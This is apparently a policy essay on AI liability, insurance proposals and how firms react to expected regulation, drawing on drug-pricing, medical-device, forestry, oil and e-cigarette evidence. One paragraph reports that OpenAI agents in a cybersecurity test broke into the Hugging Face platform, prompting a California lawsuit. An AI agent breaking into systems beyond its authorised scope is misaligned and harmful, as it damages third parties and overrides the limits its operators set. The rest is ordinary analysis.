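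Trout therefore recommends making a few leading developers buy at least $2 billion of insurance against named disasters. The rule would bar them from using a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because that would leave their incentives unchanged. Ordinary insurers would probably not sell much more than $500 million of such insurance, so the government would have to push developers to form a joint insurer or force existing insurers to offer a policy together. A requirement for $100 million of general insurance would be easier to meet but would do little to prevent disasters.

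### Laws and lawsuits that raise the expected cost

According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an AI safety advocacy group, would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. Victims would have up to six years after discovering an injury to sue. A developer that lets others download its model would remain liable for foreseeable disasters for five years after the release.

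OpenAI faces lawsuits under existing law. Eight state attorneys general sued it on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users. The cases mostly concern harm to OpenAI's own customers, and the company could probably afford the damages. Such lawsuits give developers a reason to make chatbots safer, but much less reason to prevent an attack on a power grid.

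California's lawsuit against OpenAI is more relevant to accident risk. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state sued in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. If California wins a large penalty, other developers will have reason to expect costs from failures much less serious than a disaster.

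### Proposals that would lower it

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would shield developers from liability for "critical harms", which include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. The developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

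Under SB 3444, a merely negligent developer would keep its protection. Requiring a protocol that explains how the developer assesses and reduces dangers has some value, because a court might consider it reckless for a developer to ignore its own protocol. But the threshold creates a strange incentive, since a developer whose negligence destroyed $900 million of property could owe all of it, while one that destroyed $1.1 billion could owe nothing. Nuclear operators accept compulsory insurance and give up legal defences in return for their liability limit, whereas the bill mainly requires developers to publish documents, which do not compensate anyone.

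Federal proposals differ on how far to protect AI companies from lawsuits. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act offered developers protection if they disclosed information about how they trained their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, released in March 2026, would instead expose some companies to more lawsuits. It would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, ending a law that protects online platforms from many claims over what their users post, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

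A bill that would shield AI firms from liability can affect their behaviour before it passes. If the managers of a firm worth $100 billion think there is a one in four chance that such a bill will protect it from a $1 trillion claim, the liability they expect from the accident falls from $100 billion to $75 billion. The prospect of a stricter law could not raise their expected liability above $100 billion, because the firm cannot lose more than it is worth.

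### Whether later liability deters anyone now

The prospect of a lawsuit in 2031 can influence a decision in 2026 only if the company is likely to survive, the victims can prove their case, and the managers expect to bear some of the cost. Suppose a careless release leads to $10 billion of harm five years later. If the company has an 80 percent chance of surviving until then and the victims have a 50 percent chance of proving their case, the expected payment is $4 billion. A manager who thinks she has a 30 percent chance of still having her job and shares by then may consider only $1.2 billion of that payment.

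Trout describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which firms that mainly fear bankruptcy from poor sales take even less care than the judgment-proof problem alone would lead them to take, while those that mainly fear bankruptcy from lawsuits may take more care than is efficient. AI start-ups probably belong to the first group, because falling behind a competitor is a more immediate danger than a rare accident.

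Victims may struggle to prove their case when many agents interact or when someone has altered a downloaded model. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish a company that cannot pay from one that victims never identify. The two problems have different remedies. If victims can prove only half of all cases, doubling the damages restores the incentive to take care, but only if the company can afford the larger sum.

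Making other companies share the liability could help with both problems. Under the proposed AI LEAD Act, a company that uses an AI model might have to pay in place of an insolvent developer, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A bank, for example, would then have a reason to ask about a developer's tests and finances before using its model. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill exempts these users. This keeps the pressure on the developer, but if the developer becomes insolvent, victims have nobody else to sue under the bill.

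Compulsory insurance can pay victims after a developer has closed, provided the policy still covers the earlier mistake. It also makes the developer pay yearly premiums while the managers responsible are still there, instead of facing a lawsuit years later. But premiums encourage care only if more testing lowers them, and insurers may not be able to judge AI tests well enough to set such prices.

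Another approach is to charge companies heavily for near misses, while they can still pay. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed doing this through punitive damages in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Suppose that for every 100 failures that each cause $50 million of harm, one similar failure causes $1 trillion. A company worth $100 billion could not pay the remaining $900 billion after the disaster. Adding $9 billion to the damages in each of the 100 smaller cases would account for that shortfall.

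Courts would struggle to estimate those odds. Also, $9 billion is 180 times the harm in each case, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional, so legislators would probably have to create a separate penalty. Large penalties would also give companies a reason to hide near misses, unless the law punished hiding an incident more severely than the incident.

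## Threatened regulation in the drug industry

Many of the AI laws now before legislatures will never pass, but companies may respond to them anyway. The American drug industry is a useful example because politicians have repeatedly threatened to control drug prices, and researchers have good records of the industry's share prices, research spending and clinical trials.

Price controls make a successful drug less profitable, so a company that expects them may develop fewer drugs, but it will not necessarily test the remaining ones less carefully. This limits the parallel with AI, because an AI developer that expected lower profits could either train fewer models, which would probably reduce accident risk, or test each model less, which would raise it.

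### The Clinton health plan

Bill Clinton, then running for president, announced a vague plan for health care reform in January 1992. By October 1993, as president, he had presented Congress with a detailed plan, the Health Security Act. It would have insured everyone, which should have increased drug sales, but it would also have limited the prices of important new drugs and helped buyers bargain for discounts. Congress abandoned it in 1994.

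Ellison and Mullin (2001), in *Gradual Incorporation of Information*, studied the share prices of large drug companies between those two dates. Adjusted for market movements, the shares fell 52.3 percent. On a simpler measure, an investor who held drug shares ended up 38 percent behind one who held the whole market.

Investors learned gradually what the plan would do, so Ellison and Mullin could not simply compare prices before and after an announcement. They used isotonic regression, which fits a series of downward steps to the prices and treats any temporary recovery as noise. Most of the fall was gradual, and much of it came while the plan's emphasis was moving from insuring everyone to containing costs. The head of Merck, one of the largest drug companies, had supported Clinton for president but publicly expressed disappointment by February 1993. So investors were reacting to changes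 in the plan's expected content as well as in its chances of passing. The method shows when prices fell but cannot prove that the plan caused the whole fall. Eli Lilly, a drug company, paid for part of the research.

A falling share price does not show that managers did anything differently, so Golec, Hegde and Vernon (2005), in *Pharmaceutical Stock Price Reactions to Price Constraint Threats and Firm-Level R&D Spending*, looked for a link to research spending at 111 drug and biotechnology companies. They predicted each company's research spending as a share of its assets, using its sales, assets, cash flow and similar figures. They then measured how its share price moved around four events in 1993, such as Hillary Clinton's appointment to lead the work on the plan and a newspaper report of a leaked draft, and checked whether the companies with the largest falls went on to spend less than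 predicted.

In 1994, for every 10 percent that a company's shares had fallen, its research spending was lower by 0.9 percent of its assets. The average fall around the four events was 17.8 percent, which implies a cut of 1.6 percent of assets. Since the average company spent about 30 percent of its assets on research, this amounts to a 5.3 percent cut in research spending. The published version, *Pharmaceutical R&D Spending and Threats of Price Regulation* (2010), puts the total cut at about $1 billion.

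The comparison between companies is more convincing than the estimated total drop of $1 billion, which assumes that the plan did not affect a company whose share price stayed the same. The accounts did not show a drop of that size, since the average company in the sample spent more than predicted in 1994. The estimates for 1993 and 1995 are too imprecise to rule out an effect of zero. Investors had also become reluctant to fund biotechnology companies, so some of these companies may have cut research because they were short of money, whatever they thought about future prices. The drug company AstraZeneca helped to pay for the study.

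Ellison and Mullin had a reason to doubt that research would suffer. Generic drug makers, which copy existing medicines and do little research, lost value in much the same pattern as companies that discover drugs. This suggests that investors expected the plan to take money from drug companies in general. But Golec and colleagues studied a wider sample, which included 64 biotechnology companies. Adjusted for market movements, the quarter of companies that did the most research lost about 93 percent, against 58 to 64 percent for the half that did the least. Large drug makers had profitable products to fall back on, while a small biotechnology company might own little except its research. If the same is true of AI, a threat to future profits would affect a start-up more than Google.

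Drug companies also tried to make the law look unnecessary. By mid-1993, 21 of them had pledged to keep their price rises below inflation. In a 2001 working paper, Ellison and Wolfram asked whether the companies with the most to lose from the law restrained their prices the most. They measured a company's exposure by how long its patents had left to run, how much it sold to older people and how fast its political donations were growing. The more exposed companies did raise prices more slowly in the year from October 1993, although not every measure gives a clear result. The differences between companies explain only 10 to 15 percent of the slowdown in drug price rises. Restraint may account for more of it, because less exposed companies had also signed the pledge and may have held back too.

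None of this evidence shows whether companies tested their drugs less thoroughly. A company that cut its research by 5 percent may have dropped its least promising projects. Dropping them might deprive patients of a useful treatment, but it would not expose them to an unsafe drug.

### The Inflation Reduction Act

The Inflation Reduction Act became law in August 2022 and lets Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, negotiate what it pays for some of its best-selling drugs. It also limits patients' own spending on drugs to $2,000 a year, which should increase sales. The first negotiated prices did not apply until 2026, so before then companies were responding to prices they expected.

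Frank and Graham (2025), in *Research and development intensity and the Inflation Reduction Act’s prescription drug provisions*, compared large drug companies that earn more of their revenue from Medicare with those that earn less. If expected price cuts discourage research, the more exposed companies should have cut research relative to the others after the Act passed in August 2022. The study found no evidence of this. Research spending as a share of revenue rose 1.1 percentage points more at a company with fairly high exposure (28.4 percent of revenue) than at one with fairly low exposure (16.8 percent), though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. When research was measured in dollars, the same difference in exposure was associated with about 8 percent more spending, which is statistically significant.

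The sample includes only large companies, so the study cannot show what happened at small biotechnology companies. Nearly all the sampled companies are subject to the Act, so the study would also miss any cut they all made equally. The data end in December 2024, when many research budgets still reflected projects begun before the Act. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that has supported action against high drug prices, funded the work.

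Studies that count clinical trials are less reassuring, but several of the most negative come from the National Pharmaceutical Council (NPC), a research body that drug companies support. Its researchers look at trials of approved drugs, which companies often run to find new uses for them. *Early impact of the Inflation Reduction Act on small molecule vs biologic* (Zheng, Patterson and Campbell, 2025) found that after the Act passed, companies started 45.3 percent fewer cancer trials of small-molecule drugs (mostly pills) and 32.5 percent fewer of biologics (drugs made using living cells). The Act could explain the larger drop for small-molecule drugs, because Medicare can select them for negotiation seven years after approval but must wait eleven years for biologics.

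NPC's *Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026), an update with ten more months of data, finds a smaller gap. The monthly figures for cancer below are calculated from its totals and percentages.

| New trials of approved drugs | Per month before the Act | Per month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-funded, all diseases | 144.2 | 91.5 | −36.6% |
| Government-funded, all diseases | 18.7 | 13.4 | −28.3% |
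| Industry-funded, small-molecule cancer drugs | about 24 | about 14 | −40.7% |
| Industry-funded, biologic cancer drugs | about 17 | about 11 | −36.3% |

Government agencies do not run trials for profit, so their trials give a rough idea of what would have happened without the Act. If industry trials had fallen by the same 28.3 percent as government trials, companies would have started about 103 a month. The actual number is about 11 percent lower than that, a much smaller effect than the headline figure of 36.6 percent. NPC also allowed for earlier trends and found a clear break in August 2022 for industry trials but none for government trials. But with fewer than 20 government trials a month, a modest break would be hard to detect.

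NPC calculates that small-molecule cancer drugs lost 3.4 more trials a month than biologics. About 2.4 of that difference would have occurred even if both groups had fallen by the same percentage, because companies were running more small-molecule trials to begin with.

The choice of trials probably exaggerates the decline as well. NPC counted only trials of drugs that had won approval by March 2026. A drug that entered trials in 2015 had more than ten years to win approval, but one that entered in 2024 had about two. The later years would therefore contain fewer trials even if companies had changed nothing.

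So-Yeon Kang, a health policy researcher at Georgetown University, counted industry-sponsored trials of both approved and unapproved drugs. In an interview on Health Affairs' *A Health Podyssey*, she said that overall activity had stayed stable, but that companies involved in price negotiations had started fewer trials. The drop came before the lower prices took effect. Kang thinks these companies cut back because they knew their drugs had been selected. Companies plan trials using forecasts for the next two or three years, and before Medicare chose its first drugs they could only guess whether theirs would be among them. But those companies also owned ageing best-sellers, which may have given them other reasons to change their plans.

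The findings on spending and on trials can both be right. A company might spend as much on research as before but run fewer trials of drugs whose prices Medicare will soon cut, and put the money into new drugs instead. *The Inflation Reduction Act and Drug Development* (2025), an earlier NPC study, found that trials of approved drugs fell by 42.7 percent at the 20 largest companies, more than at other companies. Yet Frank and Graham found no drop in research spending at large companies. Money may also be moving between types of drug. McCool, in *Study reveals the Inflation Reduction Act's 'pill penalty' is reducing investment*, describes research by the consultancy Vital Transformation that found less investment in small-molecule drugs, particularly those for older patients.

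How much research falls should depend on how much revenue companies expect to lose. Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier studies in *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation* and concluded that a 10 percent fall in expected revenue reduces drug innovation by 2.5 to 15 percent in the long run. But the Act cuts prices mainly for older best-sellers, and its limit on patients' costs may raise sales, so expected revenue may not have fallen by much. China's government combined large price cuts with wider insurance coverage for the same drugs. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation* that this policy led to 0.56 more trials per disease per year.

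Fewer trials of approved drugs could make patients slightly less safe, because such trials sometimes reveal side effects. But companies run many of these trials to win new customers. None of the studies in this section measures injuries, so they provide evidence about where companies invest but little about accident risk.

### Warnings in court and reassurance for investors

The industry described the Act differently to judges and to investors. In a 2023 lawsuit, its trade association, PhRMA, argued that Congress was pursuing savings "even at the cost of drastically slowing innovation". Frank and Graham contrast this with what two companies told investors on their earnings calls for the third quarter of 2024. An AstraZeneca executive called the impact "manageable" and said the company had programmes in place to increase sales volume. Sanofi's chief executive did not expect "any meaningful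 impact on our portfolio". Both companies announced large increases in research spending around the same time.

These statements do not strictly contradict each other. PhRMA spoke for the whole industry, including companies with more to lose than AstraZeneca or Sanofi, and a law can slow innovation overall without hurting every company. By late 2024 the two companies had also seen the first negotiated prices, which PhRMA had not seen when it sued.

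Still, PhRMA had reason to make the law sound ruinous, and the executives had reason to keep shareholders calm. The investor statements are probably the better guide to what those two companies expected, because executives can face lawsuits and penalties for misleading investors about their own business. A trade association risks much less by making a gloomy forecast about innovation in general. The industry's alarm in 1993 was easier to believe because its shareholders were losing money at the time. AI developers' warnings about safety bills are likewise worth comparing with what the developers tell their investors.

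### Safety rules and the care companies take

Most AI bills are closer to safety rules for drugs and medical devices than to drug price controls. Drug companies facing a price threat could cancel projects, but they could not sell a new drug without completing the trials that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires. AI developers in the United States face no comparable minimum. In the model, a firm that loses future profits and faces no new penalty takes more risk, which an AI developer could do by testing less. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion a year on research, including $100 million on safety testing. It could cut that budget by 5 percent either by trimming every project equally or by eliminating all safety testing. The modest fall in drug research in 1994 is therefore a poor guide to how much an AI developer might reduce its testing.

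In 1962 Congress strengthened the safety rules for drugs and required companies to prove that new drugs work. The law is a poor test of how companies behave when they expect stricter rules. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the industry since 1959, largely over its prices, but a strong law looked unlikely until the summer of 1962. Americans then learned that they had narrowly avoided the wave of birth defects that the sedative thalidomide had caused in Europe. President Kennedy signed the law in October, so companies had only about three months to anticipate strict rules and change how they tested drugs. The best-known study of the law, by the economist Sam Peltzman in 1973, compares the flow of new drugs before and after it passed. No study seems to have measured whether companies tested more carefully in the months before.

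The evidence is better on how the approval process affects a company's decision to be the first to seek approval for a new kind of product. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, studied three decades of American medical device approvals. The first company to seek approval for a new kind of device spent 34 percent longer (7.2 months) in the process than the company that followed it. Stern estimates that, for a high-risk device, a delay of this length costs the company at least 7 percent of what it spends to develop and launch the product. How new the technology was made little difference to the wait, but approvals were faster once the FDA had published clear guidelines. Much of the delay therefore seems to have come from uncertainty about what evidence a company had to provide. Small companies, which can least afford the delay, were less likely to go first.

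A company that expects such a delay has a reason to let a competitor find out what the regulator wants. Earlier research on drugs, by contrast, found that early applicants had an advantage. An expected licensing system for AI could therefore slow or speed up the race to release new models, depending on how regulators treat the first developer to apply. Publishing detailed standards in advance would reduce the disadvantage of applying first, which would help small developers but also remove a reason to wait. Stern measured delays and costs, not injuries. A developer that waits for a rival to apply first may use the time to test its model or to build a more powerful one.

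Required tests can produce knowledge that companies would not fund on their own. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared medical devices under American and European rules and found signs that the stricter American requirements gave buyers valuable information about device quality. Companies have less reason to run such tests voluntarily, because the tests delay sales and may show that a competitor's product is better. Stricter testing is therefore useful once it is compulsory, but this does not show that companies start testing early when they expect a requirement.

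Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, measured harm to patients directly. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of the riskiest devices must usually run clinical trials, and the approval process costs $75 million on average. Makers of moderate-risk devices must show that their product is similar to one already on sale, which costs about $24 million and takes ten months. Makers of low-risk devices need only register. The FDA sometimes moves a type of device into a lower class, and Rogers compared those types with similar ones that stayed in their class.

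The number of serious injuries and deaths linked to faulty devices did not rise significantly when devices moved from the high-risk class to the moderate one, and it fell when devices moved from the moderate class to the low one. Rogers attributes the fall to lawsuits. FDA approval often protects a device maker from claims over a faulty design, and a maker that no longer needs approval loses that protection. After the change, inventors put more emphasis on safety in their patents. Safety improved most at larger firms, which are more likely to be able to pay damages if they lose a lawsuit.

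Manufacturers described the FDA's decisions as unpredictable, so the study does not test how companies prepare for a change in safety rules. It is more informative about expected liability, because the companies took more care once they had reason to fear a future court judgment. The result may not hold for more dangerous products, since the FDA chose devices with few reported injuries for the low-risk class. Injury counts also depend on reporting, and a company that fears lawsuits may be less willing to report injuries. The result may not apply to AI either, because the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, whereas a patient whose ventilator tube fails can usually identify the manufacturer.

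Even so, Rogers's results suggest that an AI developer might take less care if it expected a bill such as Illinois's SB 3444 to pass than if it expected no new law. That bill would protect developers from lawsuits mainly in return for publishing documents.

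## The interval before a rule takes effect

During the debates over drug prices, companies had to guess whether Congress would act. Once a legislature has passed a rule and set a start date, companies face much less uncertainty, and they can use the remaining time to do things that will later be illegal, expensive or less profitable.

Suppose that from 1 September, a law requires every new AI model to undergo a government review that costs $50 million and delays its sale by four months, but exempts models already on the market. A developer had planned to finish six months of testing and release its model on 1 November, so the review would push the release to 1 March. If the developer cuts its testing to four months, it can release the model on 31 August, save $50 million and start selling six months sooner. If the law also covered existing models, the developer would have to pay for the review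 anyway and would have much less reason to hurry.

In the two-period example, a firm took more risk during the wait because its future profits had shrunk, and the Landesbanken apparently did the same over their four years. A developer that rushes for an exemption, by contrast, may expect excellent profits and hurry because the release date determines which rules apply.

### Landowners who cut their trees early

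Some of the best measurements of early action come from forestry. The red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird of the American South, nests in old pines. The Endangered Species Act bars landowners from damaging the habitat of woodpeckers on their land, which could cost them $30,000 to $200,000 in timber per colony. Owners without woodpeckers may cut freely, even if a colony lives next door. Because the birds travel up to 15 miles to find a new home, an owner near a colony can legally avoid the restrictions by cutting his pines before they are old enough to attract the birds.

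Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. A 50-year-old stand of trees with no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles had a 44.1 percent chance of being harvested over those years. The chance was 50.9 percent for a stand with 171 colonies within 15 miles, the average in the part of the state with the most woodpeckers. These figures adjust for differences in timber value, land quality and tree type.

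The difference is about one extra stand in fifteen, so most owners near woodpeckers did not cut early. Lueck and Michael think a few owners changed their plans drastically. Still, they estimate that early cutting in the Sandhills, the main woodpecker area, removed enough forest for 21 to 67 colonies under ideal conditions, when private land there had only about 84. The Act also stopped owners from cutting trees around existing colonies, and the study cannot show whether this saved more habitat than early cutting removed. *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* (Zhang, 2004) also found early cutting near woodpecker habitat.

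Landowners' response depended on how strict the rules were. In the 1990s the government roughly halved the area that owners had to protect. It also offered Safe Harbor agreements, under which an owner who protected the existing woodpeckers would face no further restrictions if more arrived. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting in that decade. But in 2006, according to Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006), owners in Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, began felling mature pines after the government told residents that it was mapping land for protection.

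Landowners reacted much more strongly when a single new rule was going to apply to everyone. In 1999, after North Carolina proposed stricter limits on draining wetlands, they drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual amount within a few months, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite. Wetland owners could expect the limits to reach them and needed only a digger to drain their land first, whereas the restriction facing owners near woodpeckers might never have reached their land.

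### The green paradox

The economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued in 2008 that climate policy could have the same effect on fossil fuels. Suppose an oil producer can pump a barrel for $10 and sell it for $70 this year or $73 next year. Waiting raises his profit from $60 to $63, so it is worthwhile if he would earn less than 5 percent by investing the $60. If the government announces a $10-a-barrel tax starting next year, waiting would leave him only $53, so he pumps now. When many producers do this, the price falls and people burn more oil before the tax starts. Sinn called this the *green paradox*.

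Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012), in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, ran the first empirical test of Sinn's argument. In November 1990 President George H. W. Bush signed a law that would limit sulphur dioxide emissions from older, dirtier power plants starting in January 1995. If Sinn's argument applied, coal should have become cheaper before then, and these plants should have burned more of it, especially high-sulphur coal.

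Coal did become cheaper on the spot market, where plants buy without a long-term contract. The price was 9 percent lower in 1990–1992 than in 1987–1989, a fall of 14 cents per million British thermal units of heat. The size of that fall depends heavily on 1988, when coal was expensive. On the same estimates, coal in 1991 was only about 5 cents cheaper than in 1989, although 1989 prices may already reflect the law, which the government had proposed that summer.

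The fall in price did not lead to a general rise in pollution. Compared with similar plants that already faced federal sulphur limits, the older plants burned no more coal overall. But those that bought more than 40 percent of their coal on the spot market increased their use by about 14 percent relative to the other older plants. Most plants had long-term contracts and could not easily take advantage of the lower price. The older plants also bought cleaner coal on the spot market from 1991, four years before they had to, particularly in states where a regulator had to approve their plans for complying.

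*Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (Norman and Schlenker, 2024) studies oil prices, using a betting market to measure expectations from day to day. In 2009 and 2010 Congress debated the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions. People could bet on whether such a cap would become law by the end of 2010, and the odds ranged from zero to 57 percent. When the odds rose, the price of oil for delivery over the next two years fell. The results imply that a bill certain to pass would have lowered these prices by 3.4 percent, compared with a bill certain to fail. The estimate from the 26 days with the biggest political news is 7.1 percent.

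The prices of copper and aluminium, which also depend on growth, showed no significant response. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that a cap would slow the economy and so reduce demand for oil. Oil prices are also unlikely to have driven the odds, because most of the big movements followed political negotiations scheduled in advance.

Norman and Schlenker estimate that passing the bill would have immediately raised world oil use by 2 percent, though they inferred this from prices rather than measured consumption. The bill failed, and they put the total effect of the debate at 8 million tonnes of oil, roughly what the world uses in a day. Lemoine (2017), in *Green Expectations*, used the reaction of coal prices to the collapse of the Senate effort to estimate that the bill's progress may have added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions. That estimate is less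 reliable because the Deepwater Horizon oil spill began in the same week.

Other research finds the opposite. In a model by the economist Ryan Kellogg, oil companies that expect demand to decline over 75 years cut their initial investment by 2 percent, because a new offshore field takes decades to pay for itself. Total investment rises in the model only if projects pay off very quickly and oil reserves everywhere are scarce enough to be very valuable. Using company accounts, Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2023) estimate in *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment* that climate policies reduced investment by listed oil and gas companies by 6.5 percent between 2015 and 2019.

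These findings are compatible, because a producer who expects the market to shrink may sell more from existing wells while drilling fewer new ones. Both effects appear in Kellogg's model, where the Gulf producers with the cheapest oil increase their output while most others hold back. Whether an expected rule speeds up an activity therefore depends largely on how quickly the activity pays off.

### E-cigarettes and the August 2016 deadline

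The American e-cigarette market is closer to AI, because companies were racing to launch products before a cut-off date. The FDA published its rule, *Deeming Tobacco Products* (2016), on 10 May, and it took effect on 8 August. From that day, new e-cigarettes needed the agency's approval before going on sale. Products already on the market could stay there for up to three years while their makers applied and waited for a decision.

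Companies had three months to launch products before the rule took effect, and many did. Fortune's *Why E-Cigarette Makers Just Launched a Flood of New Products* (2016), a Reuters report, quotes a lawyer for several of them who doubted that any other period had seen as many launches. Mistic had planned to launch a device with prefilled liquid pods sometime that year, and its staff worked 14-hour days to have it ready in time. The president of a cigar maker covered by the same rule said his company had tried to do "in 90 days what we usually do in three years".

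These accounts are good evidence that the deadline changed what companies did, because the managers gave it as their reason and described the schedules they had abandoned. They are weaker evidence of how many extra products reached smokers. *Trends in Unit Sales of Flavored and Menthol Electronic Cigarettes* counts 594 e-cigarette products on the American market in February 2016 and 565 in January 2017, so its count shows no surge. Many companies had met the deadline with small shipments and prototypes, which secured a product's legal status without putting it in many shops. New products may also have replaced old ones between the two counts.

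Sales did rise at the time. CStore Decisions' *E-Cigs See Market Lift* (2016) reports that unit sales at convenience stores grew 22 percent in the four weeks ending 7 August. The head of a trade association attributed the growth to companies that did not intend to comply and had "dumped" their stock. Those companies were leaving the market, so they had little reason to worry about their reputations.

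This evidence doesn't show whether the rushed products were more dangerous. A company that squeezes three years of work into 90 days has less time to find faults, but a new flavour or a redesigned package may need little testing. An AI developer could do the equivalent of a small shipment by releasing a model to a few customers before the cut-off to secure an exemption, then opening it to everyone later. The early release would do little harm by itself, but the wider one could be dangerous if the model hadn't been through the tests that a new model would need.

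### What AI laws exempt

The European Union's AI Act offers several exemptions of this kind. Its duties for general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) began on 2 August 2025, but Article 111 gives models on the market before that date until 2 August 2027 to comply. Duties for high-risk systems, such as tools for choosing job applicants and AI that keeps machinery safe, were due to start on 2 August 2026. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them just before the deadline (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

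| EU duties | Start date | Treatment of products already on the market |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Must comply by 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Exempt unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Exempt unless the design changes significantly |

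The extra two years for existing general-purpose models helped developers less than it might seem. The European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains that the Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, so for the first year developers of new models had legal duties but risked no Commission fine. The exemption mattered mainly in the second year, and by then the leading developers had replaced most of the models it covered.

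Existing models do not have to meet every requirement even in 2027. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the Commission's guidelines do not require a developer to retrain an older model if this is impossible, or to recover information about its training data if that would be a disproportionate burden. The developer must disclose and justify any such gap. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, a modified model gets the same extension if both it and the original were on the market before the cut-off. This may also have encouraged companies that adapt other developers' models to release their versions sooner.

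The exemption for high-risk systems gives companies a much stronger reason to hurry, because it has no general end date. A company that starts selling a recruitment tool before 2 December 2027, when the high-risk requirements take effect, may never have to meet them. Systems intended for public authorities are the exception, and must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of when they were launched. The Omnibus postponed the start date, which gave companies another 16 months to launch exempt products.

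An exemption that ends when the design changes also discourages improvements. Di Maria and colleagues describe this effect in American power plants. In the 1970s Congress limited sulphur emissions from new plants but not old ones, so owners ran their old boilers longer and pollution fell more slowly than policymakers had hoped. The owner of an exempt recruitment tool might likewise put off a redesign that would fix a serious fault, because the redesign would bring the whole tool under the law.

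The Act's outright bans do not exempt systems launched before the bans take effect. From 2 December 2026, for example, it is illegal to sell systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company could still profit from such a product until that date, but launching early would not let it keep selling the product afterwards.

Developers also gain little by releasing a model before American state laws take effect. The New York and Illinois laws start in January 2027. Their main duties, such as reporting serious incidents, apply to the company, so a developer that releases a model in December 2026 would still have to report an incident involving it in February 2027.

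The 18-month delay in the draft SAFE AI Act would leave a longer gap, enough for a developer that releases a major model every four months to release four. But the emergency power to stop dangerous models would apply almost immediately, so it could still be used against a reckless model released during the wait. How much the delay encouraged developers to rush releases would depend mostly on how the final text treated models released before the start date.

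### How to tell a rush from ordinary competition

AI developers already hurry to release before their rivals, raise money and keep their customers, so a launch shortly before a legal deadline does not show that the deadline caused it. The e-cigarette makers described both their original schedule and their reason for changing it. Similar evidence for an AI model would be an internal plan with a later release date and a message saying that the company made the release earlier to avoid a rule.

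Without such documents, researchers could compare releases in the weeks before and after a cut-off. Suppose developers normally release three important models a month. Six releases in July and none in August would suggest that companies had launched August's models early, while six in July and three in August would be more consistent with a busy July. Researchers could also check whether, in the weeks before a European deadline, new models reached Europe unusually soon after their American launch. But with so few leading developers, one delayed model could change the result.

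At least one major release, OpenAI's GPT-5, missed the European cut-off for the two-year extension. It came out on 7 August 2025, six days too late. The model may not have been ready a week earlier, but if the extension had been worth a great deal, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to speed up the work, as Mistic did with its 14-hour shifts.

A training run is harder to study because developers rarely announce when one starts or when they had planned to start it. The main difficulty with data centres is that construction also depends on customers, electricity, permits and chip supply, so a company that builds faster after a bill appears may just have received its chips.

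The research on oil suggests that expected rules could affect data centres and training runs differently. A data centre ordered in 2027 might open in 2029 and need many more years to pay for itself, so its owner has to consider the rules that will apply in those years. An owner that expects the government to limit how fast models improve may build less. A developer that already has the chips may respond to the same expectation by using them for a bigger training run while it still can. A firm that did both would have less debt and a more powerful model, which would lower its financial risk and probably raise its accident risk.

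### The race for position

A firm may also hurry because it expects a rule to preserve competitors' ranking at the time the rule takes effect. Under a licensing system, existing developers may get the first licences while newcomers wait. A limit on how fast models can improve, which the SAFE AI Act would allow, could have a similar effect. If officials let every developer improve by the same percentage each year, whoever was ahead at the start would stay ahead.

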